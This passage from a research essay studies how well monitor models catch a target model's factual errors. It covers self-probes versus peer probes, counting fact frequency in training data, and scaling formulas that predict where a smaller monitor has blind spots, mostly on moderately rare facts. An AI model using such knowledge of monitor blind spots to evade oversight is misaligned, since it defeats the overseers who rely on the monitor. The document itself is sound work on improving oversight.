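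Something similar happened with real data when Lu's correctness probes followed the model's opinion of its answers instead of the truth. In Lu's simple model of the hidden states, such a probe reads a mixture of two signals, correctness and the model's opinion. When the two conflict, they push the score in opposite directions, and the ranking depends on which is stronger. A probe can therefore contain real information about correctness and still rank the conflict cases backwards, just as a peer probe can contain useful information about the target and still fail on questions where the models disagree.

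### Whether the replies meet this problem

In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues address the related objection that questions near the limit of what models know might be unusual in some way that favors self-probes, even if the target has no private knowledge. They reply that harder questions should then hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the peer probes lost much more. This is a reasonable answer to a general change in the questions, but it doesn't address the selection problem, which predicts that the peer probe will lose more. In the example above, the peer probe falls from 0.80 to 0 while the self-probe stays at 0.5.

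The result in mathematics is a better reply, because it shows that selecting disagreements doesn't always make the self-probe win. Ashuach and colleagues chose the disagreements in the same way and found no advantage for the self-probe. On GSM1K, when they used the best layers instead of averaging over layers, the best peer beat the three smaller models' self-probes by 0.09 to 0.145, though the disagreement subsets for those models had only 142 to 216 questions.

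However, the selection penalises a peer only if its hidden states reveal something about its own success that the target's hidden states don't. The models may have had no such signal in mathematics, since the probes read their hidden states before they started working on the problem. Selection would then have no effect to produce in mathematics, but it could still explain the whole advantage on facts. It could also explain why the advantage grows over the layers, because a peer also retrieves facts in its middle layers, so any penalty would start to appear there.

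But even this explanation requires some model to have a private signal about its own success. If the signal that misleads the peer probe were public, the target's hidden states would contain it too, and the self-probe would make the same mistakes. So the factual results are fairly good evidence that at least some of these models have private signals about whether they can recall a fact, but poor evidence about how strong the target's own signal is or whether it would help a monitor that already has the peer's hidden states.

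Even a large advantage on the disagreement subset would be hard to use directly. To tell whether a question belongs to the subset, a developer needs the correct answer and both models' results, which already show what the developer was trying to predict. In actual use, questions where the models agree are mixed with questions where they disagree.

### Adding the target's hidden states to the peer's

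A cleaner test measures how much the target's hidden states add to the peer's, using all the questions:

gain = AUC(peer and target together) − AUC(peer alone)

1. Train a probe on the peer's hidden states to predict whether the target will be right.
2. Train another probe on both models' hidden states, with the same questions and labels.
3. Score both probes on the same new questions, including those on which the models agree, and subtract.

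In the example with 1,000 questions, the peer probe alone has an AUC of 0.80. Adding the target's uninformative hidden states leaves the AUC at 0.80, so the gain is correctly zero. If the target's hidden states predicted its success perfectly, the joint probe would have an AUC of 1 and the gain would be 0.20. The joint probe can still use the peer's success as a clue, but the target's hidden states can correct the prediction where that clue is wrong.

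This test also uses more of the data. In the example, only 4% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer have both answers in the disagreement subset. In another 32% of pairs, the peer gets both questions right or both wrong, so the peer probe can't order them and a private signal from the target could help.

A researcher could also correct the original test without training new probes by scoring the existing probes separately on the questions the peer got right and those it got wrong. The peer's success is constant within each group, so detecting it doesn't affect a probe's score. In the example, both probes would score 0.5 in both groups, and the false advantage would disappear.

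A positive gain from the joint probe can have causes other than self-knowledge. The target's hidden states may just provide a second reading of public features, such as the question's topic. To rule this out, a researcher could add a third model's hidden states instead of the target's and compare the gains. Only the target's gain beyond the third model's would count as self-knowledge.

The number of inputs is another difficulty, because a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and a probe with thousands of additional inputs can fit chance patterns in its training questions. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoid much of this problem by training a separate predictor on each source of information and combining only the predictors' scores, so the hidden states add just one number per answer to the final model.

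A shuffle can show whether the added information is tied to individual questions. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether copies of a small model, stored with different amounts of rounding, disagree when the model is wrong. Once shuffled across questions, measures of this disagreement added nothing to a confidence-based predictor (a gain of 0.000, with a 95% interval of −0.001 to 0.002). A stricter control shuffles only among questions from the same task with similar confidence, which keeps any general link to task and confidence and removes only the information specific to a question. In the joint test, a researcher could shuffle the target's hidden states among questions of the same topic and difficulty.

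The comparison should also include direct measures of difficulty where they exist. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the gain from hidden states read just before the final answer fell from 0.095 to 0.032 on 599 logic questions once the baseline included proof length and prompt length. The smaller gain was not distinguishable from zero. If a peer represents difficulty poorly, adding the target's hidden states could produce a similar gain even if the target has no private knowledge.

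The gain might not carry over to other questions either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests correctness probes on the dataset they were trained on and on two others. On the other two, Llama's probes kept 81% of their lead over always predicting the more common outcome, while Gemma's and Qwen's did worse than that rule on average. A developer who plans to use a joint probe on unfamiliar facts should therefore test it on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

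### The closest tests so far

Nobody appears to have published the joint test for a target and a peer, or written about the selection problem. Li and colleagues used the same kind of comparison, but they added the target's hidden states to what an outsider could get from its prompts and outputs. Their baseline combined the question, the text and length of the answer, the probabilities the target gave to its words, and its consistency over repeated attempts. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions.

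When the models had to recall the identifier of a known weakness or attack technique, adding hidden states raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.0387 when the baseline also included the full text of its response.

On the recall task, the hidden states alone predicted errors better than they did on multiple choice, but adding them to the baseline helped less. Li and colleagues explain that the baseline was already close to perfect. The errors were identifiers that don't exist, and a predictor given only the identifiers in Qwen's answer already had an AUC of 0.9826. A probe's own AUC is therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to an existing monitor. Their baseline didn't include a peer's hidden states, so we can't tell from these results how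 much of the gain a peer could have supplied.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that read a model's hidden states from the original conversation with monitors that read the same model's hidden states as it processed an altered version. The researchers altered the conversation by paraphrasing the text, putting it all in one message or adding a system prompt. The monitors predicted whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the target model's answer. The researchers tested four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters.

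The monitors with the original hidden states had the highest average AUC in every setting, but their lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014. The same model could recover most of the useful information by rereading the conversation. A peer would presumably recover less, so the advantage over a peer may be larger.

Oldfield and colleagues also borrowed the idea of scoring on disagreements, selecting cases in which paraphrasing the conversation changed whether the hint altered the model's answer. Every predictor did worse on these cases. A simple measure of how strongly the model preferred its answer, which had done well overall, scored up to 0.275 lower on them than on the rest. The monitors with the original hidden states still did best, often by a larger margin than before.

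Their selection seems fairer than choosing questions on which a target and its peer disagree. The result of the paraphrased conversation determined which cases to include, but the monitors scored on those cases read the original wording. None of them had direct access to the result that the selection had made misleading. Researchers could do something similar with facts by choosing questions on which the target disagrees with a third model. This would still lower a peer's score somewhat if the peer knew the same facts as the third model.

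Whether a gain counts as private also depends on what the peer is allowed to see. Singh and colleagues point out, about a different experiment, that a model can have privileged access compared with an observer limited to one context but not with one who can sample its choices. A peer monitor that could ask the target the same question eight times might learn much of what a monitor could learn from the target's hidden states. If the target gave the same year for the museum every time, the peer would have some evidence that the target knew the date.

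## Counting how often a fact appears in training data

The comparisons of self-probes and peer probes so far mixed common and rare facts. To find out whether the target's advantage comes from the rare ones, researchers need to estimate how often each fact appeared in the target's training data. For the button museum, the ideal measure would be the number of times the training text says, in any wording, that the museum opened in 1931. No program can reliably find every such statement in trillions of words, so researchers count something easier and hope it correlates with the ideal count.

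### Counting documents that mention both halves of a fact

Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as Dante and Florence, in four steps.

1. Run an entity linker over every training document. This is a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" should lead to the same entry.
2. For each entry, store a list of the documents that mention it.
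3. Run the linker on the question and its accepted answers. Keep the most common entity among the answers, and the question entity that shares the most documents with it.
4. Count the documents that are on both lists.

Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. After that, each count only requires comparing two lists.

A document can mention both halves of a fact without stating it. A local history might mention the button museum in one chapter and a flood in 1931 in another. Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 trivia questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and 40% contained nothing useful. This hardly matters for common facts, because a fact with 3,000 shared documents is still common if only 1,000 of them state it. But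 if each document has a one-in-three chance of stating the fact, there is a 30% chance that none of three shared documents does. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with a count of zero, attributing the zeros to linking errors, so their counts can't identify facts that a model never saw.

Even so, the counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Separate counts for the subject and the answer also correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions for which fewer than five documents mentioned both.

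In oversight, a developer usually doesn't have the correct answer to a new question, so they can't count how often it appears with the subject. They can count the subject alone, but subject counts stopped working for the rarest facts. Counting the subject together with the target's answer doesn't solve the problem either, since a low count could mean that the fact is rare or that the answer is wrong. Counts of the subject with the correct answer are therefore most useful before deployment, on test questions with known answers.

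### Whether frequency causes the difference

The models apparently had trouble with rare facts because they had to recall the answers, not because the questions were harder to understand. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest shared documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when given a passage containing the answer.

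Kandpal and colleagues then tested the link directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 trivia questions from each range of counts (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document that mentioned both halves of any of these facts, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the rest and compared the two on the affected questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many such documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because the first model had already done badly.

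The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this can't easily explain why the decline was concentrated on facts with many documents. The experiment is good evidence that models learn the facts from these documents. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because the first model already did poorly on them, and it doesn't show how much one more document would help. Measuring that would require training a series of models with different numbers of documents about the same facts.

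### Searching for exact strings

An entity linker needs a database entry, and a small museum may not have one. String search works for any name. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a tool that counts any string in a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses a suffix array, which is easiest to see with a corpus of seven words, "the museum opened and the museum closed". The tool takes the text from each word to the end and sorts these seven pieces alphabetically:

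| Rank | Text from this word to the end | Position of first word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and the museum closed | 4 |
| 2 | closed | 7 |
| 3 | museum closed | 6 |
| 4 | museum opened and the museum closed | 2 |
| 5 | opened and the museum closed | 3 |
| 6 | the museum closed | 5 |
| 7 | the museum opened and the museum closed | 1 |

All the pieces that begin with "the museum" are next to each other, at ranks 6 and 7, so the count is 2. A computer can find the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list. With 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each one takes about 41 steps.

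Building an index of that size took about two days on one 128-core machine with 10 terabytes of disk. A count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the string is. Liu and colleagues host a public search page for several open corpora, and their tool can also find documents that contain several strings, such as the museum's name and "1931". A researcher with a fixed list of names can instead use the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines all the names into one search structure and looks for them in a single pass through the text. This needs no stored index, but new names require another pass.

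Both methods find only the exact text they are given. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured how much this matters on English Wikipedia. For example, "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or the Buffalo Bills football team. An article about the team may also call it "the Bills" or just "the team". They labelled mentions by combining Wikipedia's links, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. They then compared searches for 1,000 entities, using a language model to judge whether each piece of text mentioned the right entity.

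At least 97% of the pieces of text retrieved using their labels were correct matches. The figure fell to 84% for an exact search on the official name as the search returned more text, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included known aliases. The aliases brought in so many false matches that the results got worse, although they should help a search find mentions it would otherwise miss.

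The better labels take a lot of computing time to produce. Labeling 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of what the open model OLMo 2 trained on, took five days on eight H100 graphics processors. At that rate, the same hardware would need about 15 years to label all of OLMo 2's training text.

Repeated documents cause a different error. If 40 tourist websites copy one page about the museum, a search counts 40 documents, but they contain only one account of when it opened. The count can also differ from how often the model was trained on the fact, because the developer may have removed the copies before training or trained on the same text several times. A researcher can at least report the count with and without near-identical copies.

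### Using fame as a stand-in

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a fact's popularity by the monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article, without searching the training data. They sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions called PopQA. Page views are easy to look up, even without knowing the correct answer to a question, and can be used for models such as GPT-3 whose training text is secret.

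The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models from 6 billion parameters up to GPT-3 scored between 15% and 19%.

Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, or say "red" when asked for a colour. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and showed no trend with page views. A researcher who mixes question types could therefore mistake an easily guessed rare fact for one the model remembers. It is safer to compare rare and common facts of the same type.

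Page views measure what people look up, which may not match what the training text contained. Gottesman and colleagues compared several measures on PopQA using their own 1-billion-parameter model. The number of text chunks that mentioned both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either alone. They found the same for models trained on more than Wikipedia.

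### Facts learned and forgotten during training

A model can learn one fact and forget another that has the same count. Gottesman and colleagues tested their model every 20,000 training steps and recorded which facts it had started or stopped answering correctly. For each interval, they counted the training chunks that mentioned both halves of each fact. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 such chunks and forgot 5.2% of those with more than 1,000. Both learning and forgetting were more common for facts that appeared more often.

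The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, so when a fact appears may matter as well as how often. The wording may also matter. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, the ones the model got right had a slightly larger share of chunks that referred to both halves by name, not by a pronoun or description. Wording can't explain the results for the rarest facts, because all their chunks used explicit names.

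These results come from a small model trained only on Wikipedia, and a fact counted as learned if the model answered a single question about it correctly. Some of the apparent forgetting may be a lucky answer at one test followed by a wrong one at the next.

### Recognising a fact that appeared once

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on much rarer facts. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to count names in OLMo 2's training text, then selected frequent names and names that appeared exactly once. Another model wrote multiple-choice questions from passages that mentioned these names. Each question had four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share it knows is (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. The last two columns show this share.

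| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, names seen once | Accuracy, frequent names | Share known, seen once | Share known, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.64% | 86.54% | 38% | 82% |
| 13B | 60.92% | 87.73% | 48% | 84% |
| 32B | 68.23% | 92.20% | 58% | 90% |

The shares are probably too high, because a model can rule out implausible options. The same models scored between 33% and 44% on questions about events after their training ended, even though Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the models could answer without options. Using those scores as the guessing rate would lower the share known among names seen once to roughly 30% for the 7B model and 44% for the 32B model, though the questions are different. A name that appeared only once may also refer to something that other documents describe in different words, which exact matching misses.

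Ye and colleagues conclude that the models recognise rare facts but can't reliably produce them, partly because a linear probe scored 84% on names seen once, while the 7B model answered only 54% of the questions correctly. However, the probe predicts whether the model's answer is right, so it could score well by detecting when the model lacks a fact. The 84% is therefore not the share of facts the model has stored.

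Calderon and colleagues provide more direct evidence, using a passage-completion test to check which facts a model has encoded. The strongest models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones. But when they had to answer without step-by-step thinking, they recalled the rare facts they had encoded much less often than the popular ones.

To produce a fact, a model has to give it a higher probability than every alternative, whereas in multiple choice it only has to rank it above the other options. Suppose that, after training on one document about the button museum, a monitor gives a 5% probability to the correct year, 1931, 8% to 1924, and about 1% or less to any other year. It will most likely answer 1924 when asked for the date, but pick 1931 when the options are 1887, 1931, 1950 and 1968. In oversight, it sees only the target's answer. It might accept 1931, since 5% is far above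 the average for 500 possible years, but it would be even more likely to accept 1924. A monitor that has learned a fact only weakly can therefore catch many random errors and still miss the most plausible one.

A count measures how often a model saw a fact in training. How much knowledge that implies depends on the task, so anyone who wants to predict a monitor's verdicts should compare counts with its verdicts on single answers rather than with its recall.

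Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. The 32B model judged 92.31% of its answers correctly for frequent names and 67.04% for names seen once. It would have scored 92.20% and 68.23% by approving every answer, so these figures are not evidence that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Results that don't fit a simple count

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) found no clear link between name frequency and the benefit of familiar names. They gave models 100 Wikipedia introductions with 12 questions each, then replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell from 80.92% to 75.61%. If the drop occurred because the model had seen the original names so often, documents with more frequent names should have had larger drops. They measured frequency with Infini-gram counts and found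 a correlation of −0.103 (95% confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028).

This is weak evidence against counting as a way to predict recall, because the model was given the document and didn't need to remember the facts. All the documents were about famous topics, so frequency varied little, and an average over all the names in a document can hide a rare one. Tighidet and colleagues say that training exposure could still matter. Still, the result suggests that name counts may not predict how well a monitor will reason about a document it has been given.

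A subject's popularity also matters more for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, then measured how many facts from a reference collection appeared in the list. It sorted the subjects by the number of statements in their Wikidata entries.

| Model | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
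|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 listed a larger share of the facts about popular subjects, while Llama 4 Scout listed few about any subject. Llama's results may be flat just because it writes short lists, so they don't necessarily mean that it knows rare and common facts equally well. The prompt may also have exaggerated the trend for the other two models, because it included guidance that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only 5 or 10. In a related test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski think was deliberate caution. It is therefore hard to tell from an open-ended list whether a model doesn't know a fact or just left it out.

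The number of Wikidata statements about a subject is a loose measure of frequency, since volunteers or automated imports can fill in an entry for a subject that few documents mention. The selection also left out the most obscure subjects, because every subject needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 Wikidata statements.

Confident errors may follow a different pattern from errors in general. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on PopQA and counted wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. These were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views, not for the least viewed. A monitor that relies on the target's confidence may therefore do worst on moderately obscure facts, where the target has perhaps learned enough to answer confidently.

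### Choosing a measure

The best available measure depends on how much of the target's training text a researcher can search.

1. **The corpus is open, as with OLMo 2.** Count the documents that contain both the subject's full name and the answer, using exact search or an entity linker. Remove near-identical copies, then read a sample of the matches for rare facts to estimate how many state the fact. Add an alias only if a sample shows that most of its matches are right.

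2. **The corpus is partly open.** Count in the published part and in one or two similar open corpora. Kandpal and colleagues found that five corpora ranked trivia facts in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Most of those facts appeared in 100 to 100,000 documents, so the agreement may be weaker for rarer ones. It is safer to sort facts into broad groups, such as 1–10 and 10–100 documents, and set aside any that land in very different groups in different corpora.

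3. **The corpus is closed.** Use counts from open corpora if the answers are known, and page views or Wikidata statements if only the subjects are. Sort facts into a few wide groups, and don't treat a low value as proof that the model never saw the fact.

In all three cases, a test of the measure should compare facts of the same type and use a few hundred questions with known answers. Both the target and the monitor answer each question, and the monitor also judges right and wrong answers one at a time. If accuracy doesn't rise with the measure, the measure can't help predict blind spots in those models, either alone or in a formula that combines it with model size. Attribution scores, which estimate how much particular documents contributed to an answer, can help check individual facts, but they also require access to the training text.

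## Forecasting the gap in recall from model size and frequency

Large models recall many facts that small ones miss, so a developer can't tell whether a model knows a fact just from how often the fact appears in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues, among others, linked recall to frequency and model size, and *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) later combined the two in one formula. A developer can use it to estimate how much better a large target model recalls a topic than a small monitor does, without testing either model.

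### Checking 8,913 references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. One group was education, girls' education, school dropout, and school dropout prevention in rural areas. Since they couldn't search any model's training text, they estimated how often each topic appeared in it from the number of works on that topic in OpenAlex, an open database of publications. The counts ranged from 8.6 million works on energy to 32 on rural dropout prevention.

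The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each one and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier would score 0.60. Smith and colleagues multiplied each reference's score by a relevance score of 0, 0.5 or 1 from another language model, and called the result "quality".

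The lead author co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit this conflict of interest, the other four authors checked its accuracy without using his ratings. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings. All 17 disagreements were real papers it failed to confirm, so its mistakes probably made the models look slightly worse.

### The formula and the idea behind it

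Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training):

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to z, while a tenfold increase in works adds 0.46. A model ten times larger should therefore match the smaller model's score on a topic with about 1/1,650 as many works.

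The formula's shape comes from an idea about how models store facts. A model has far more facts than independent directions in its hidden states, so it has to store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When it retrieves one fact, it also picks up traces of others as noise. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. A larger model should therefore have less noise, and a fact that appears more often in training should have a stronger signal. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise. If both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of log P and log S terms, as in the formula.

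This idea motivates the formula but doesn't prove it. Smith and colleagues chose σ because it is a simple way to keep scores between 0 and 1. The formula explains 59.9% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.599), and a straight line explains almost as much, 56.6%. Model size alone explains 42.1%, and the number of works adds another 17.8 percentage points.

If frequency drives recall, larger models should also get less famous papers right. Smith and colleagues looked up the citation counts of correctly referenced papers for ten models that had enough of them. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. These medians combine all topics, so some of the drop could come from the larger model succeeding more often on narrow topics, where papers tend to have fewer citations. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that citation counts strongly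 correlated with the accuracy of GPT-4.1's computer science references. The model reproduced the details almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,000 citations.

### Forecasts for a target and a monitor

Smith and colleagues forecast quality for one model at a time, but a developer can make one forecast for the target and another for the monitor, then subtract. For example, the target might have 405 billion parameters, the monitor 8 billion, and the topic might be climate change, with about 1,200,000 works.

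1. The topic adds 0.46 × log₁₀ 1,200,000 = 2.796 for both models.
2. The target's size adds 1.48 × log₁₀ 405 = 3.859. The total is 3.859 + 2.796 − 5.19 = 1.465, and σ(1.465) = 0.81.
3. The monitor's size adds 1.48 × log₁₀ 8 = 1.337. The total is 1.337 + 2.796 − 5.19 = −1.057, and σ(−1.057) = 0.26.
4. The forecast gap is 0.81 − 0.26 = 0.55.

The table gives the same calculation for other topics and for a larger pair. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the scores shown, because of rounding.

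| Works on the topic | 405B target | 8B monitor | Gap | 1,600B target | 70B monitor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,600,000 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The gap for the smaller pair is widest on a common topic. For the larger pair, the gap is wider at 1,000 works than at 1,200,000, because the 70B monitor does fairly well on common topics.

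### Where the gap is widest

The totals inside the brackets always differ by 1.48 log₁₀(P_T / P_M), where P_T and P_M are the sizes of the target and the monitor. Changing the topic moves both totals by the same amount. The curve σ is steepest at a total of 0, where the score is one half, and flattens equally on both sides. The gap is therefore widest when the two totals are equally far from 0 on opposite sides, so that one score is as far above one half as the other is below it. From any other position, moving both totals towards this balance widens the gap, because the score on the steeper part of the curve changes faster.

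Setting the two totals to add up to 0 gives

log₁₀ S = (5.19 − 0.74 log₁₀(P_T × P_M)) / 0.46

For the 405B and 8B models, the product of the sizes is 3,240 and its logarithm is 3.511. This gives log₁₀ S = 5.635, or about 430,000 works. At that value, the models score 0.78 and 0.22, a gap of 0.56. For the 1,600B and 70B models, the product is 112,000 and its logarithm is 5.049. This gives log₁₀ S = 3.160, or about 1,450 works, where the models score 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46.

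The size of the widest gap depends only on how many times larger the target is than the monitor. It is 0.11 when the target is twice the monitor's size, 0.35 when it is ten times as large and 0.63 when it is a hundred times as large. If a developer doubles the size of both models, the widest gap stays the same but moves to topics with about a ninth as many works.

The formula predicts that the gap is largest in a middle band of topic frequency, where the target recalls much more than the monitor. This band moves towards rarer topics as both models grow. On topics rarer than those in the band, the gap shrinks because the target recalls little too. Among the smallest models, recall was so poor that eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited a first author named Smith on all 24 topics.

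However, the gap is an average over all questions, including those the target gets wrong. A blind spot concerns questions the target can answer, and on those the monitor falls further behind as topics get rarer. Suppose that quality is the share of facts a model knows, and that the 405B target knows everything the 8B monitor knows. The monitor then lacks 68% of what the target knows about a topic with 1,200,000 works, 85% at 1,000 works and 88% at 32. The share levels off at about 92%. The target gives fewer right answers on the rarest topics, but the monitor is less likely to be able to confirm each one.

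### Models of the same size

The formula always forecasts a gap of 0 for two models of the same size, but a peer monitor can still have blind spots. The gap is the share of facts that only the target knows minus the share that only the monitor knows, and these two shares can cancel out. If each model knew a different half of the facts, the gap would be 0, yet the monitor would know none of the facts the target knew.

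If the target and the monitor each know a share q of the facts, independently of each other, the chance that only the target knows a given fact is q(1 − q). This chance is highest, at 0.25, when q = 0.5. For two 70B models, the recall formula gives q = 0.5 at about 220,000 works. At 1,000 works, q is 0.25 and the chance is 0.19. At 32 works, q is 0.15 and the chance is 0.12.

For two 8B models, q would reach 0.5 only at about 240 million works, far more than any of the 24 topics has. A blind spot would therefore be more likely on common topics than on rare ones, the opposite of what we would expect if rarity alone caused blind spots. Two 405B models would reach q = 0.5 at about 780 works.

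These figures are probably too high, since models trained on similar web pages are likely to recall many of the same facts. The real figures depend on how much this recall overlaps, which researchers have to measure.

### The middle band in single facts

Smith and colleagues scored whole topics, but an overseer often has to check a single fact. Li's questions each test a single fact and are sorted into seven tiers, from common to obscure. Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's in each tier gives a rough check on the middle band.

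| Tier (1 is the most common) | Llama 3.1 70B minus Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V4 Pro minus Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Both gaps are small in the lowest and highest tiers and large in the middle ones, and the gap for the larger pair peaks on more obscure facts. But Li's method partly produces this pattern. Li ran each question on six models of increasing size and assigned it a tier based on the smallest model that answered it correctly. Tier 4, for example, contains questions that Qwen3 235B answered correctly and Qwen3 32B didn't, so other models of about those sizes will probably differ there too. Still, none of the models in the table were among those six, so the results suggest that roughly the same facts are hard for models from different developers.

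The second column also depends on letting DeepSeek V4 Pro think step by step before answering. When it answered directly, its lead over Llama 3.3 70B was at most 0.06 in every tier. DeepSeek has about 1,600 billion parameters and Llama about 70 billion, so a forecast of that lead from size alone would be badly wrong.

Li changed the scoring after Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) pointed out in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the first version's scoring didn't match its description. The table uses the revised scores, which subtract nothing for wrong answers.

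A newer monitor of the same size may not narrow the gap in recall much. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. To narrow the gap, a developer would probably need a larger monitor or one with access to sources.

### Experiments that control frequency

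In both of these studies, the researchers could not control the models' training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained their own models and could decide how often each fact appeared. They mixed ordinary web text with biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer.

In one experiment, 10,000 biographies made up 1% of the training text. Gu and colleagues divided them into 100 groups that appeared at different rates, then looked for the rate below which a model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold rate fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to 1/size^1.15. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts that appeared about one-fourteenth as often.

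They explain this by a limit on how much a model can store. A small model reduces its errors more by using its capacity for patterns common in web text than by memorising rare biographies. Once a model is large enough, using further capacity for the biographies reduces its errors more, so it starts to learn them. The change can be abrupt. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of a set of biographies that made up 20% of its training text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. When the biographies made up a larger share of the text, models of that size did learn them.

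The same document count can mean different things for a target and its monitor if their training sets differ in size. A fact that appears in 100 documents makes up a much larger share of a small training set than of a large one. Dividing each count by the size of the training set would be a reasonable correction.

The thresholds also provide a simple explanation for the middle band. If the relationship held for much larger models, a 405B target's threshold would be about 90 times lower than an 8B monitor's. The target would recall facts whose frequency fell between the two thresholds, but the monitor wouldn't. Both would recall more common facts, and neither would recall rarer ones. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in released Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views to measure frequency, although the strength of the trend varied between model families.

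A tenfold larger model makes up for facts about 14 times rarer in one formula, and for topics with about 1,650 times fewer works in the other. The figures probably differ so much because Smith and colleagues count works on a topic, and a new paper mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. The formulas would agree if ten times as many works made each fact only about 2.3 times as frequent. A developer therefore shouldn't use the number of documents that mention the button museum as S in the formula.

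### How far off a forecast can be

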